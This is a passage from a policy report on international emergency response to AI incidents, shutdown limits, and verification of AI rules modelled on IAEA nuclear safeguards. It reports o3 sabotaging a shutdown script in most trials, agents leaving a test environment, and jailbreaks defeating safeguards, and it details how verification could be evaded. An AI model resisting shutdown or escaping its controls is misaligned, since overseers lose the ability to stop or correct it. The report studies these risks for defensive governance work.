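The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that the operator doesn't offer to others. OpenAI was running a test, mainly on an internal model. A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The draft text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, which may explain the gap. The bill also allows an emergency order only once an incident "has occurred". Congress could fix both problems by including internal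 models and allowing a short pause when there is a credible danger.

Chinese authorities have added AI to their existing disaster response system. Zhang and colleagues report that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. The guidance on generative AI emergencies follows the four phases of China's general emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. But Zhang and colleagues consider the means of preparing for a catastrophe underdeveloped. Their own proposal, which they liken to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes, is that developers commit in advance to safety measures for dangerous capabilities. It mainly addresses the first two phases.

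*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), from the American think tank RAND, divides the response into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. It urges governments and developers to prepare all of these together before an incident. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, also published by RAND in 2025, considers what governments could do if a hostile system had already spread around the world, including shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing other software to hunt the system. None of these looks like a dependable solution, and the first two would do enormous damage. The study is a good argument for funding early containment.

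*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett et al., 2025) sets out what governments would need in order to stop dangerous AI development and use altogether. The requirements include knowing where advanced chips are, concentrating them in data centres that governments can monitor, and preventing the spread of model weights. The paper recommends that governments build this capacity before deciding whether to use it. An incident protocol requires far less, because it needs to stop only one system. Some of the same capacity would still help, because officials who know which data centres can run a large model would know whom to contact during an incident.

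### What governments have practised

The IAEA regularly tests the arrangements under the nuclear conventions. In its largest recent exercise, in June 2025, more than 70 countries spent a day and a half responding to a simulated accident at a Romanian power plant. These exercises reveal mundane but serious faults, such as a telephone number that nobody answers at night.

Responders have had much less practice with AI incidents. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, brought together more than 50 AI experts to talk through a simulated AI security incident, and it later published a playbook for sharing information. Such a discussion tests what people would decide, but not whether they can shut down an AI system.

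*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed the readiness of 24 countries. It found that emergency response and cross-border exercises were among the clearest gaps. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for mitigating risks and controlling how people deploy AI. The assessment used public information, so it could have missed secret plans. For risks with widespread and irreversible consequences, the report recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment and keeping options for human takeover, rollback and shutdown. Its contributors included people from Huawei, Alibaba and the University of Cambridge, which suggests that shutdown itself is not a divisive idea.

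As a simple exercise, officials in one country could send an invented trace of an attack to a developer in another on a Sunday night, and time how long the developer takes to identify the model, pause it and account for every copy. If the developer used a test model, customers would not be affected.

### Where a shutdown fails

Open-weight models are the clearest limit on stopping an AI system across borders, because nobody can recall them after release. If people had downloaded a dangerous model 100,000 times and authorities got 99 percent of the copies deleted, 1,000 would remain. The deletions would greatly reduce a harm that needs many users, such as mass fraud, but would do little against one that needs a single determined group, such as a biological attack.

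Governments can still slow the spread of a model after its weights are released. Download sites can remove it, and cloud providers can refuse to run it. That refusal matters for the largest models because few people own the computers needed to run them. Providers could recognise exact copies by a digital fingerprint, but changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. For the worst capabilities, the only dependable control is to test the model before anyone releases the weights. After release, defenders have to repair the weaknesses the model can exploit. Open-weight models can help them do this, as Hugging Face found, so banning all such models would also deprive defenders of a useful tool.

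**Armed forces** will not let foreigners inspect or switch off their systems, and most AI rules exempt them. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar problem in their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation or war, and to try to make its own weapon harmless if one was involved. Neither gained access to the other's weapons. A similar agreement for military AI could use the new incident channel between the United States and China. It would depend on each side noticing and admitting its own failures.

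A state may also refuse to act against a model on its territory, perhaps because it denies the incident or benefits from it. Other countries can then act only on the parts of the system within their reach. If country A in the shipping example protected its developer, country B could order the shipping company to stop using the agent, and country C could have the rented servers switched off. Country D could block the traffic, though the agents might reroute it. These measures would give countries more time to respond, but the model could start again with new accounts and servers.

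The power to shut systems down can do harm. A government could invent an emergency to cripple a foreign competitor or silence a service its critics use. Anthropic complained that the June directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed that the government was worried about a jailbreak, and says that the demonstration it reviewed exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The government may have had better evidence that it did not share, but outsiders had no way to tell. An international protocol could require written reasons, an independent review within days, and orders that expire unless renewed.

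Hackers might also attack the mechanism. A single control that could stop every major model would be a very attractive target, since using it could halt hospitals and banks in many countries at once. States can avoid creating one by leaving the controls with each developer and sharing only authenticated requests to use them, which a second person checks before anybody acts. The check takes minutes, so governments might let developers pause a test immediately but require confirmation before they shut down a widely used product.

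The AI system could also interfere with a shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 trials. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. The trials were artificial, but they support keeping shutdown controls on separate machines that the model can't access.

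## Nuclear safeguards: checking what states declare

A government that has agreed to report or shut down dangerous AI models might secretly break its word, so other governments will want a way to check. The most extensive system states have built for checking this kind of promise covers nuclear material. The IAEA applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states in 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

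### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, openly treats its members unequally. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire any and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, these members get access to nuclear technology for power, medicine and research, and the five promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Nearly every state has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never have. A member may leave on three months' notice.

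Inspections are just as unequal, with the IAEA checking countries without nuclear weapons most closely. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states voluntarily offer selected facilities for inspection and, as NEI Magazine notes, may later withdraw material from safeguards. In India, Israel and Pakistan, the IAEA checks only particular facilities and items.

Those countries accept this partly because they want to know that their neighbours have no weapons either, and partly because the main exporters of reactors and fuel won't sell to a state that refuses inspection. Many of them complain that the five have done too little to disarm.

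### From a declaration to the Security Council

Suppose a state without nuclear weapons opens a plant that makes reactor fuel. Safeguards there have five steps:

1. **Declaration.** The state gives the IAEA the plant's design and a list of its nuclear material. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the drawings.
2. **Accounting.** The operator records everything that enters or leaves, and regularly measures what is there. The state sends the figures to the agency.
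3. **Seals and cameras.** Inspectors put seals on containers they have checked, and cameras watch the stores and exits between visits.
4. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the records with the state's reports, count containers, measure some of them and take samples for a laboratory.
5. **A finding.** If the inspectors can't explain something, the agency's Director General can take it to the Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit. If the board finds that the state has broken its agreement, it must tell all the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

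Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every state, and any of the five nuclear powers in the treaty can veto them.

The possible anomalies listed in the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary include a broken seal, a large gap in the accounts and a refusal to let inspectors in. A state that refuses inspectors therefore still comes under suspicion, though its refusal can keep them from getting proof.

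### How much, and how soon

The IAEA judges how much missing material would matter using a unit called the significant quantity. Its 2022 glossary defines this as roughly the amount from which someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts, and sets targets for detecting a theft in time.

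Uranium can be used in weapons only after enrichment, which raises its share of the isotope uranium-235. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 percent uranium-235, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, fresh | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
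| The same materials inside used fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 percent enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The targets are not strict enough to guarantee a warning. A state with plutonium metal and a workshop ready could make the parts for a weapon in ten days, well before the next monthly check, although it would still have to assemble them. Safeguards deter states from taking material by making it likely that others will find out, but they don't physically prevent it.

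### Balancing the books

The basic calculation is one that any warehouse would recognise:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

At a power station, where the material sits in numbered fuel assemblies, the amount unaccounted for should be zero. A plant that dissolves used fuel and separates the plutonium has to measure liquids and powders instead of counting items, and some plutonium sticks to the pipes. The amount unaccounted for at such a plant is almost never zero, even if everybody is honest.

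Take a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant. It starts the year with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 560 kg:

500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560 = 40 kg

The missing 40 kg is five significant quantities. But the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 percent (one standard deviation) at plants of this kind, which here is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In most years, measurement error alone would produce a shortfall or surplus of more than 40 kg.

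The agency usually sets its tests so that a plant with nothing missing triggers a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time. In this case the alarm would sound at about 132 kg. Stealing 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to about 6 percent. The chance would reach 90 percent only if the state stole about 234 kg, enough for 29 weapons.

More frequent stocktaking helps somewhat. If the plant took stock every month, the same 1 percent error would apply to only about 667 kg. The uncertainty would fall to 6.7 kg, and a sudden theft of 8 kg would set off the alarm about a third of the time. But a patient thief could take 700 grams a month and have enough for a weapon within a year.

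### What seals, cameras and inspections add

Measurements would have to be about 30 times more accurate to catch a theft of 8 kg reliably, so better scales can't close this gap. The agency therefore also watches the routes by which plutonium could leave. If cameras and radiation detectors cover every exit and show no plutonium leaving, a 40 kg discrepancy in the books is much less worrying. At large reprocessing plants, inspectors are on site whenever the plant is running.

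Seals save work as well. Once inspectors have measured and sealed the containers in a store, they can check the seals next time and remeasure only a sample of the containers. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, and the state has secretly emptied four of them. Inspectors who open 44 cans at random have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty can. If they open only six, the chance is about 20 percent. The agency has used these two probabilities as its "high" and "low" levels of detection, and it can choose between them according to the risk.

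States can try to cheat at each step. The glossaries describe dummy fuel assemblies, false records, tampering with cameras, and material borrowed from another plant for the day of the inspection. Each trick tends to defeat one check but not the others. For instance, borrowed plutonium makes the count correct, but it has to pass a camera on the way in, and the other plant is short if inspectors visit it on the same day.

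However, all of these checks start from what the state has declared, so they are of no use at a plant the agency does not know about.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The declared material was largely where it should have been. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found that Iraq had secretly been trying to enrich uranium by several methods. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

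Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide the history of safeguards at 1991. Before then, the agency mainly checked whether a state's declaration was correct, and afterwards it also had to check whether the declaration was complete. It began a reform programme in 1993, and in 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to accept.

A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs, which can reveal microscopic traces of uranium. Around 2021, the IAEA counted 136 states with a protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

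The agency can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the state has the protocol. Otherwise, it can conclude only that the declared material remains in peaceful use. According to figures Hiroshima for Peace published a few years ago, 45 countries were in that position. The agency had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 others, and it was still evaluating 60 more that had the protocol.

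### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it had admitted. The agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and, in March 1993, announced that it would leave the treaty.

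The IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council, which only called on North Korea to reconsider. The United States then negotiated a deal in 1994 under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and the IAEA verified the freeze with seals and cameras for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium secretly. North Korea broke the seals, expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

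The accounting had worked well, exposing a false declaration within months from a few samples. But the treaty let a state benefit from membership and then leave with what it had learned, and no government was willing to accept the consequences of stopping it.

### Iran up to late 2026

In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The original rule required a state to send a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, while a stricter rule requires it as soon as the state decides to build. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the stricter rule and the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified.

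On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States did so on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Inspectors later returned, and in November 2025 the agency's head reported that they had checked many of the facilities the attacks had spared (IAEA (2025)). That access ended on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again. Since then the agency has inspected only the Bushehr power plant, in early June and mid-September. Murphy (2026) reports that Iran was still refusing access to the bombed sites in late November.

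The most worrying gap concerns Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, which the IAEA estimated at 440.9 kg just before the first attacks. It would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they haven't seen it for a year and a half. In February the agency noticed vehicles moving regularly around a tunnel entrance at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but satellite pictures can't show what the vehicles were carrying.

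Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

Iran argues that it can't resume normal inspections under the threat of further attacks. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), it also wants assurances that information about its programme will stay confidential. The four Western governments that pressed for inspections say that no technical obstacle remains, and the agency insists that a state cannot suspend its obligations. Their legal case looks strong, but Iran's worry has some basis, since a precise list of nuclear sites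 is useful to anybody who wants to bomb them. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, and afterwards the outside world no longer knew where the uranium was.

### Detecting a violation and responding to it

These cases failed at different points, and a better inspectorate would have helped with only some of them.

| Case | Did the agency detect it? | What did states do? |
|---|---|---|
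| Iraq, before 1991 | No | Dismantled the programme, but only after a war fought for other reasons |
| North Korea, 1992–2006 | Yes, within months | Negotiated a freeze, then failed to prevent a weapon |
| Syria, 2007 onwards | Only after Israel had bombed a suspected secret reactor | Referred the case to the Security Council in 2011, without result |
| Iran, 2002–2025 | Partly, with help from exiles and intelligence services | Imposed sanctions, made a deal in 2015, lost it, then two states attacked |
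| Iran, since June 2025 | It can't tell | Waited 15 months to refer the case |

The board itself caused the last delay. Its rules required it to report Iran after the finding of June 2025, but it put this off at five meetings in the hope that Iran would change course, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The statement acknowledges that waiting did not improve Iran's cooperation. The board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September 2026 to report Iran, with Russia, China and Niger against.

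Sanctions are unlikely to follow. After a similar referral in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it didn't. This time Russia and China reject the referral itself and can veto any action (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The council met on 27 October, and the agency's head again asked Iran for access.

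Inspectors do much better when a government wants to be believed, as happened in South Africa and Syria after their politics changed. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991, and the agency spent about two years checking the country's nuclear history against production records. Syria's new government is now helping to settle questions that had been open for fifteen years (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*).

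### What safeguards cost, and how long they took

The IAEA's regular budget for safeguards has recently been roughly €150 million to €170 million a year, plus some voluntary contributions. About 900 people work on safeguards, which cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. The system is cheap given how much depends on it, and the IAEA has complained that funding hasn't kept up with demand.

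The greater burden was the time safeguards took to develop. States founded the agency in 1957, and it made its first inspection in 1962. Inspections covering all of a country's declared material began only in the 1970s, under the NPT. The 1997 protocol gave inspectors a broad right to look for undeclared activities, but only in states that accepted it. Even after the discoveries in Iraq, that protocol took six years, far longer than the accident treaties took after Chernobyl.

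### A checklist for other technologies

Nuclear safeguards depend on several features of nuclear technology and of the treaty. An "IAEA for AI" would need an equivalent of each feature, or a way to work without it.

| Feature | In nuclear safeguards | What to ask about AI |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce ingredient | Every weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make | Does every dangerous system need something scarce, such as advanced chips? |
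| A measurable quantity | Inspectors can weigh it, and theft leaves less behind | What would an inspector count, and would misuse change the count? |
| Few facilities | About 1,300 locations, most of them large and fixed | How many sites could train or run a dangerous model? |
| Time to react | Days to a year between theft and weapon parts | How soon after a violation could the harm occur? |
| A search beyond the declaration | Swabs, satellite pictures and visits at short notice | What traces would a secret project leave? |
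| Protected secrets | Inspectors see sensitive sites but must keep what they learn confidential | Can anyone check a model without being able to steal it? |
| A benefit to withhold | Access to reactors, fuel and technology | What would a state lose by refusing? |
| Acceptable inequality | The strongest states face the lightest checks | Would the strongest states submit to the heaviest? |

The last question may be the hardest. The nuclear powers accepted the NPT because it let them keep their own weapons while restraining everyone else. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so an AI regime that copied this arrangement would exempt the companies it most needed to inspect. To avoid that, both governments would have to accept the kind of inspections that the NPT requires only of non-nuclear states.

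## Whether rules on AI could be verified

The evidence an inspector needs depends on what a rule covers. The four claims below, ordered from easiest to hardest to verify, correspond to most of the rules that states might want to check.

| Claim | What an inspector must establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one in use | Two sets of weights and code are identical | Chips that could prove this may not withstand attack by a state |
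| No training run exceeded a limit | Where the chips are and what they computed | States can hide chips, and training looks much like other work |
| The model passed agreed tests | The tests were honest and would have exposed a dangerous model | Nobody can yet write such tests reliably |
| Nobody hid an incident | Something missing from the records did not happen | The developer keeps the records |

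Most proposals for verification start with chips because hardware is easier to check than behaviour. A chip is a physical object with a serial number, it can be in only one place at a time, and few factories can make it. A model's behaviour depends on what people ask it and which tools they connect to it. The model may do something dangerous once in a million tasks, or only when it isn't being tested.

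### The methods and how ready they are

Two reports cover most of the methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a scenario in which the United States and China check each other and either would spend billions of dollars on cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The time estimates below are Scher and Thiergart's, from November 2024.

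| Method | What it can detect | How a state might evade it | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Declared chips that go missing | Leave chips off the register | Under 1 year |
| Data-centre inspection | Chips added or removed at a known site | Use an undeclared site | Under 1 year, or 2 for continuous monitoring |
| Location checks by the chip | A chip that has left its declared area | Extract the chip's secret key | 2–4 years |
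| Secure processor in or beside the chip | Forbidden computations | Tamper with it, or plant a flaw during manufacture | 2–5 years |
| Power and network measurements | Activity unlike the approved work | Disguise training as ordinary use | Under 2 years |
| Recomputing part of a training run | A false account of the run | Do the forbidden work in undeclared chip time | 1–5 years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Keep the group small and loyal | Under 1 year |
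| Satellite intelligence | Large undeclared sites | Build small or disguised ones | Under 1 year |

Scher and Thiergart stress that giving inspectors access can often replace technology. An inspector who is allowed to read the code on a chip doesn't need a secure processor to classify it, but few governments would let a rival's inspector read the code.

The longer estimates have slipped. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought secure location checks were at least two years away. In 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, knew of no significant progress on chips that inspectors could monitor remotely, and expected them to take another two to five years. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed on-chip meters and hardware off-switches as research projects. It listed physical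 inspection, power monitoring and the analysis of trade data as usable now. The longer estimates evidently count from when somebody funds the work.

Baker and colleagues believe each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. But they think states could get around the technical layers until there is much more research, which leaves the three layers that rely on people. Those three can fail together, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

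### Finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a small number of factories could record each chip and track it to a data centre. Because China is building its own supply chain, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

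A chip could later confirm its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. A delay can make the chip appear farther away but never nearer. To fake a location, a cheat would have to copy the chip's secret key to a device closer to the server.

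Chips already sold are the greater problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look unusual on such a small building. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like a hotel's or a hospital's, and a site with 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre container. One image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. This is only one public study, and intelligence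 agencies may do better, but a deliberately hidden site would also be harder to find than those in the sample.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing verification methods on chips subject to export controls before a treaty depends on those methods. For example, officials could compare a buyer's declared use of the chips with its line of business, or audit how much computing a cloud provider supplies to each customer.

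### Finding out what the chips are doing

Training a model and running one both consist of simple arithmetic, so an inspector can't tell them apart by looking at individual operations. But chips communicate much more during training, when thousands of them must keep exchanging large updates to the model. A group of chips that only answers questions sends out little besides text.

Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips with very slow links between them. Suppose each link carries one megabyte a second, which is plenty for text. If a model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes and takes more than two days to send. A training run needs thousands of updates, so it would take decades. The method needs no access to code and little new technology, but researchers keep finding ways to train with fewer and smaller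 exchanges, which makes it less effective.

Inspectors can also recompute parts of a training run that a developer has declared. If the developer divides its record into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50, inspectors who recompute 60 at random have about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one. This takes only 6 percent of the original computing, but it requires a data centre that both governments trust with the model's code and weights.

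Inspectors can confirm that the declared work took place by recomputing it, but they also have to account for the chips' remaining time to rule out other work. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4 percent of the total. Inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of the time to rule out such a run.

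That may be too much to ask. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that extra auditing could limit the error in companies' accounts of their computing to about 6 percent, even if the companies tried to cheat. In this example, a 6 percent error would be enough to hide one and a half forbidden runs a month. With a limit of 10²⁶, however, a forbidden run would need the whole data centre for nearly four months, and even a crude audit would detect it.

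Better records would help with either limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data. Inspectors could then check a developer's later account against the fingerprints. The method does not help with undeclared chips.

### A limit that loses its meaning

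*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that the efficiency of AI training grows about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to a model that first takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and shows how many H100s could train an equivalent model in 100 days, at the same speed per chip as above.

| Years later | Operations needed | H100s for a 100-day run | Could outsiders find the site? |
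|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 11,600 | Usually, by satellite |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,900 | With difficulty |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 320 | Probably not by satellite, as it fits in a few containers |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 54 | Only with inside information |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 9 | Only with inside information |

To keep covering models of the same ability, legislators would have to cut the limit tenfold about every 15 months, or about every 25 months at the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues used in their draft agreement. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for groups of thousands of chips running for months. At either rate, inspectors would soon be looking for much smaller groups.

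The past rate may not continue, and the table counts only the final training run. Finding a more efficient method takes many experiments, so a secret project would need more chips than the table shows unless it could copy the method from somebody else.

Existing limits on training compute already miss some of the models they were meant to cover. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic has urged regulators since June to use 10²⁵ instead. California and New York still use 10²⁶. If efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year, lowering the limit to 10²⁵ would make up for only 15 months of progress.

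*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computing. Another user replied that the statement covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more computing. The correction is fair, but a regulator would still have to explain why a limit meant for frontier models misses models that advanced the frontier.

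A limit could instead apply to what a model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit wouldn't go out of date as training became more efficient. But loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later, when developers train it to write code and solve scientific problems. Inspectors would also need access to the model itself, which is much more sensitive than a count of chips.

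### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States have drafted a treaty that combines many of these methods. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until people know how to do it safely. They think that could take decades.

The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, fewer than were used to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need advance approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who check on site that the developer uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted. People may keep using existing models but may not train them much further.

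Within 120 days, states must move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared data centres. They must update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory and use cameras, power measurements and recomputation to check what the chips do. If they can't be sure, the chips must be switched off. The United States and China each have a veto over the technical body that runs the system.

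Small hidden sites are a weakness in the treaty. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so one small site poses little danger. But the treaty also has to stop people from combining many such sites, and Scher and colleagues concede that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. To detect them, they would rely on sales records, police powers and whistleblowers.

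Without a ban on some research, more efficient training would also defeat the treaty's limit on training within a few years. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could match today's 10²⁶ in about two and a half years. The treaty therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable, and inspectors would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do it. This ban is the hardest part of the treaty to defend, because people can develop ideas without a data centre and much of the same research makes useful software cheaper.

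The treaty also leaves the chips in place, so a country with 100,000 H100s that withdrew could in principle complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips but decided against it so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI. They rely on other states to react quickly, but the nuclear cases give little reason to expect that.

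Critics may also fear that a body with the power to track chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence in the hands of one company would concentrate power far more, but that answer persuades only people who think superintelligence is near. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet, and propose starting with transparency measures.

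### Testing a model without being able to copy it

An inspector who receives a model's weights could copy the model, and a developer who sees the test questions could train the model to pass. A trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a chip, could solve both problems in four steps:

1. The developer loads the encrypted weights and the inspector loads the encrypted questions.
2. The chip runs only code that both sides have approved.
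3. It releases the test score and a fingerprint of the weights and code, signed with its secret key.
4. The inspector later asks the system that customers use for its fingerprint. If the two match, it is the same model.

Scher and Thiergart considered this nearly solved in theory and estimated that making it work would take one to four years. At the time, the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 worked only on single chips, while large models need several. Nvidia had also not designed the mode to resist advanced physical attacks, which a state could carry out on chips in its own data centres.

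Fingerprints can also fail to match when nobody is cheating, because developers often change a model between outside testing and release. The rules would have to specify which changes require a new test. The fingerprint should also cover the instructions and tools around the model, because a model with the same weights can behave very differently when it has access to a bank account.

Until the hardware is ready, confidentiality depends on people and contracts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this works between a willing company and an evaluator it trusts. METR saw a lot of internal information and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and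 whether its findings depended on them. Readers still can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions, and a rival government would probably not accept that.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. An international version could give each side an evaluator it trusts, who would see the evidence on site and report only a conclusion.

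### Joint tests by national institutes

Some governments already test models together. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published the results of a joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The American institute also found that publicly known jailbreaks got past most of the safeguards it tested. A month later the two institutes published a similar test of OpenAI's o1.

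That November, institutes from nine countries and the European Union also formed an international network. Its members have run shared tests on the same models, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, and in 2025 they tested agents in several languages. This helps them tell whether a difference between two scores comes from the model or from how each institute ran the test. Without such work, two governments could test the same model honestly, get different scores, and accuse each other of cheating.

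These tests show how the version a developer supplied performed on the day of testing. They don't prove that customers get the same version. Companies take part voluntarily, and China was not a founding member of the network.

Open-weight models would be a good place for American and Chinese institutes to start. In September 2025 the American institute, by then called CAISI, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it had downloaded and run on its own servers. Institutes in both countries could download the same model file, check by cryptographic hash that their copies are identical, run the same tests and compare results. Neither side would have to reveal secrets, and both would learn how far they can agree on what a test result means.

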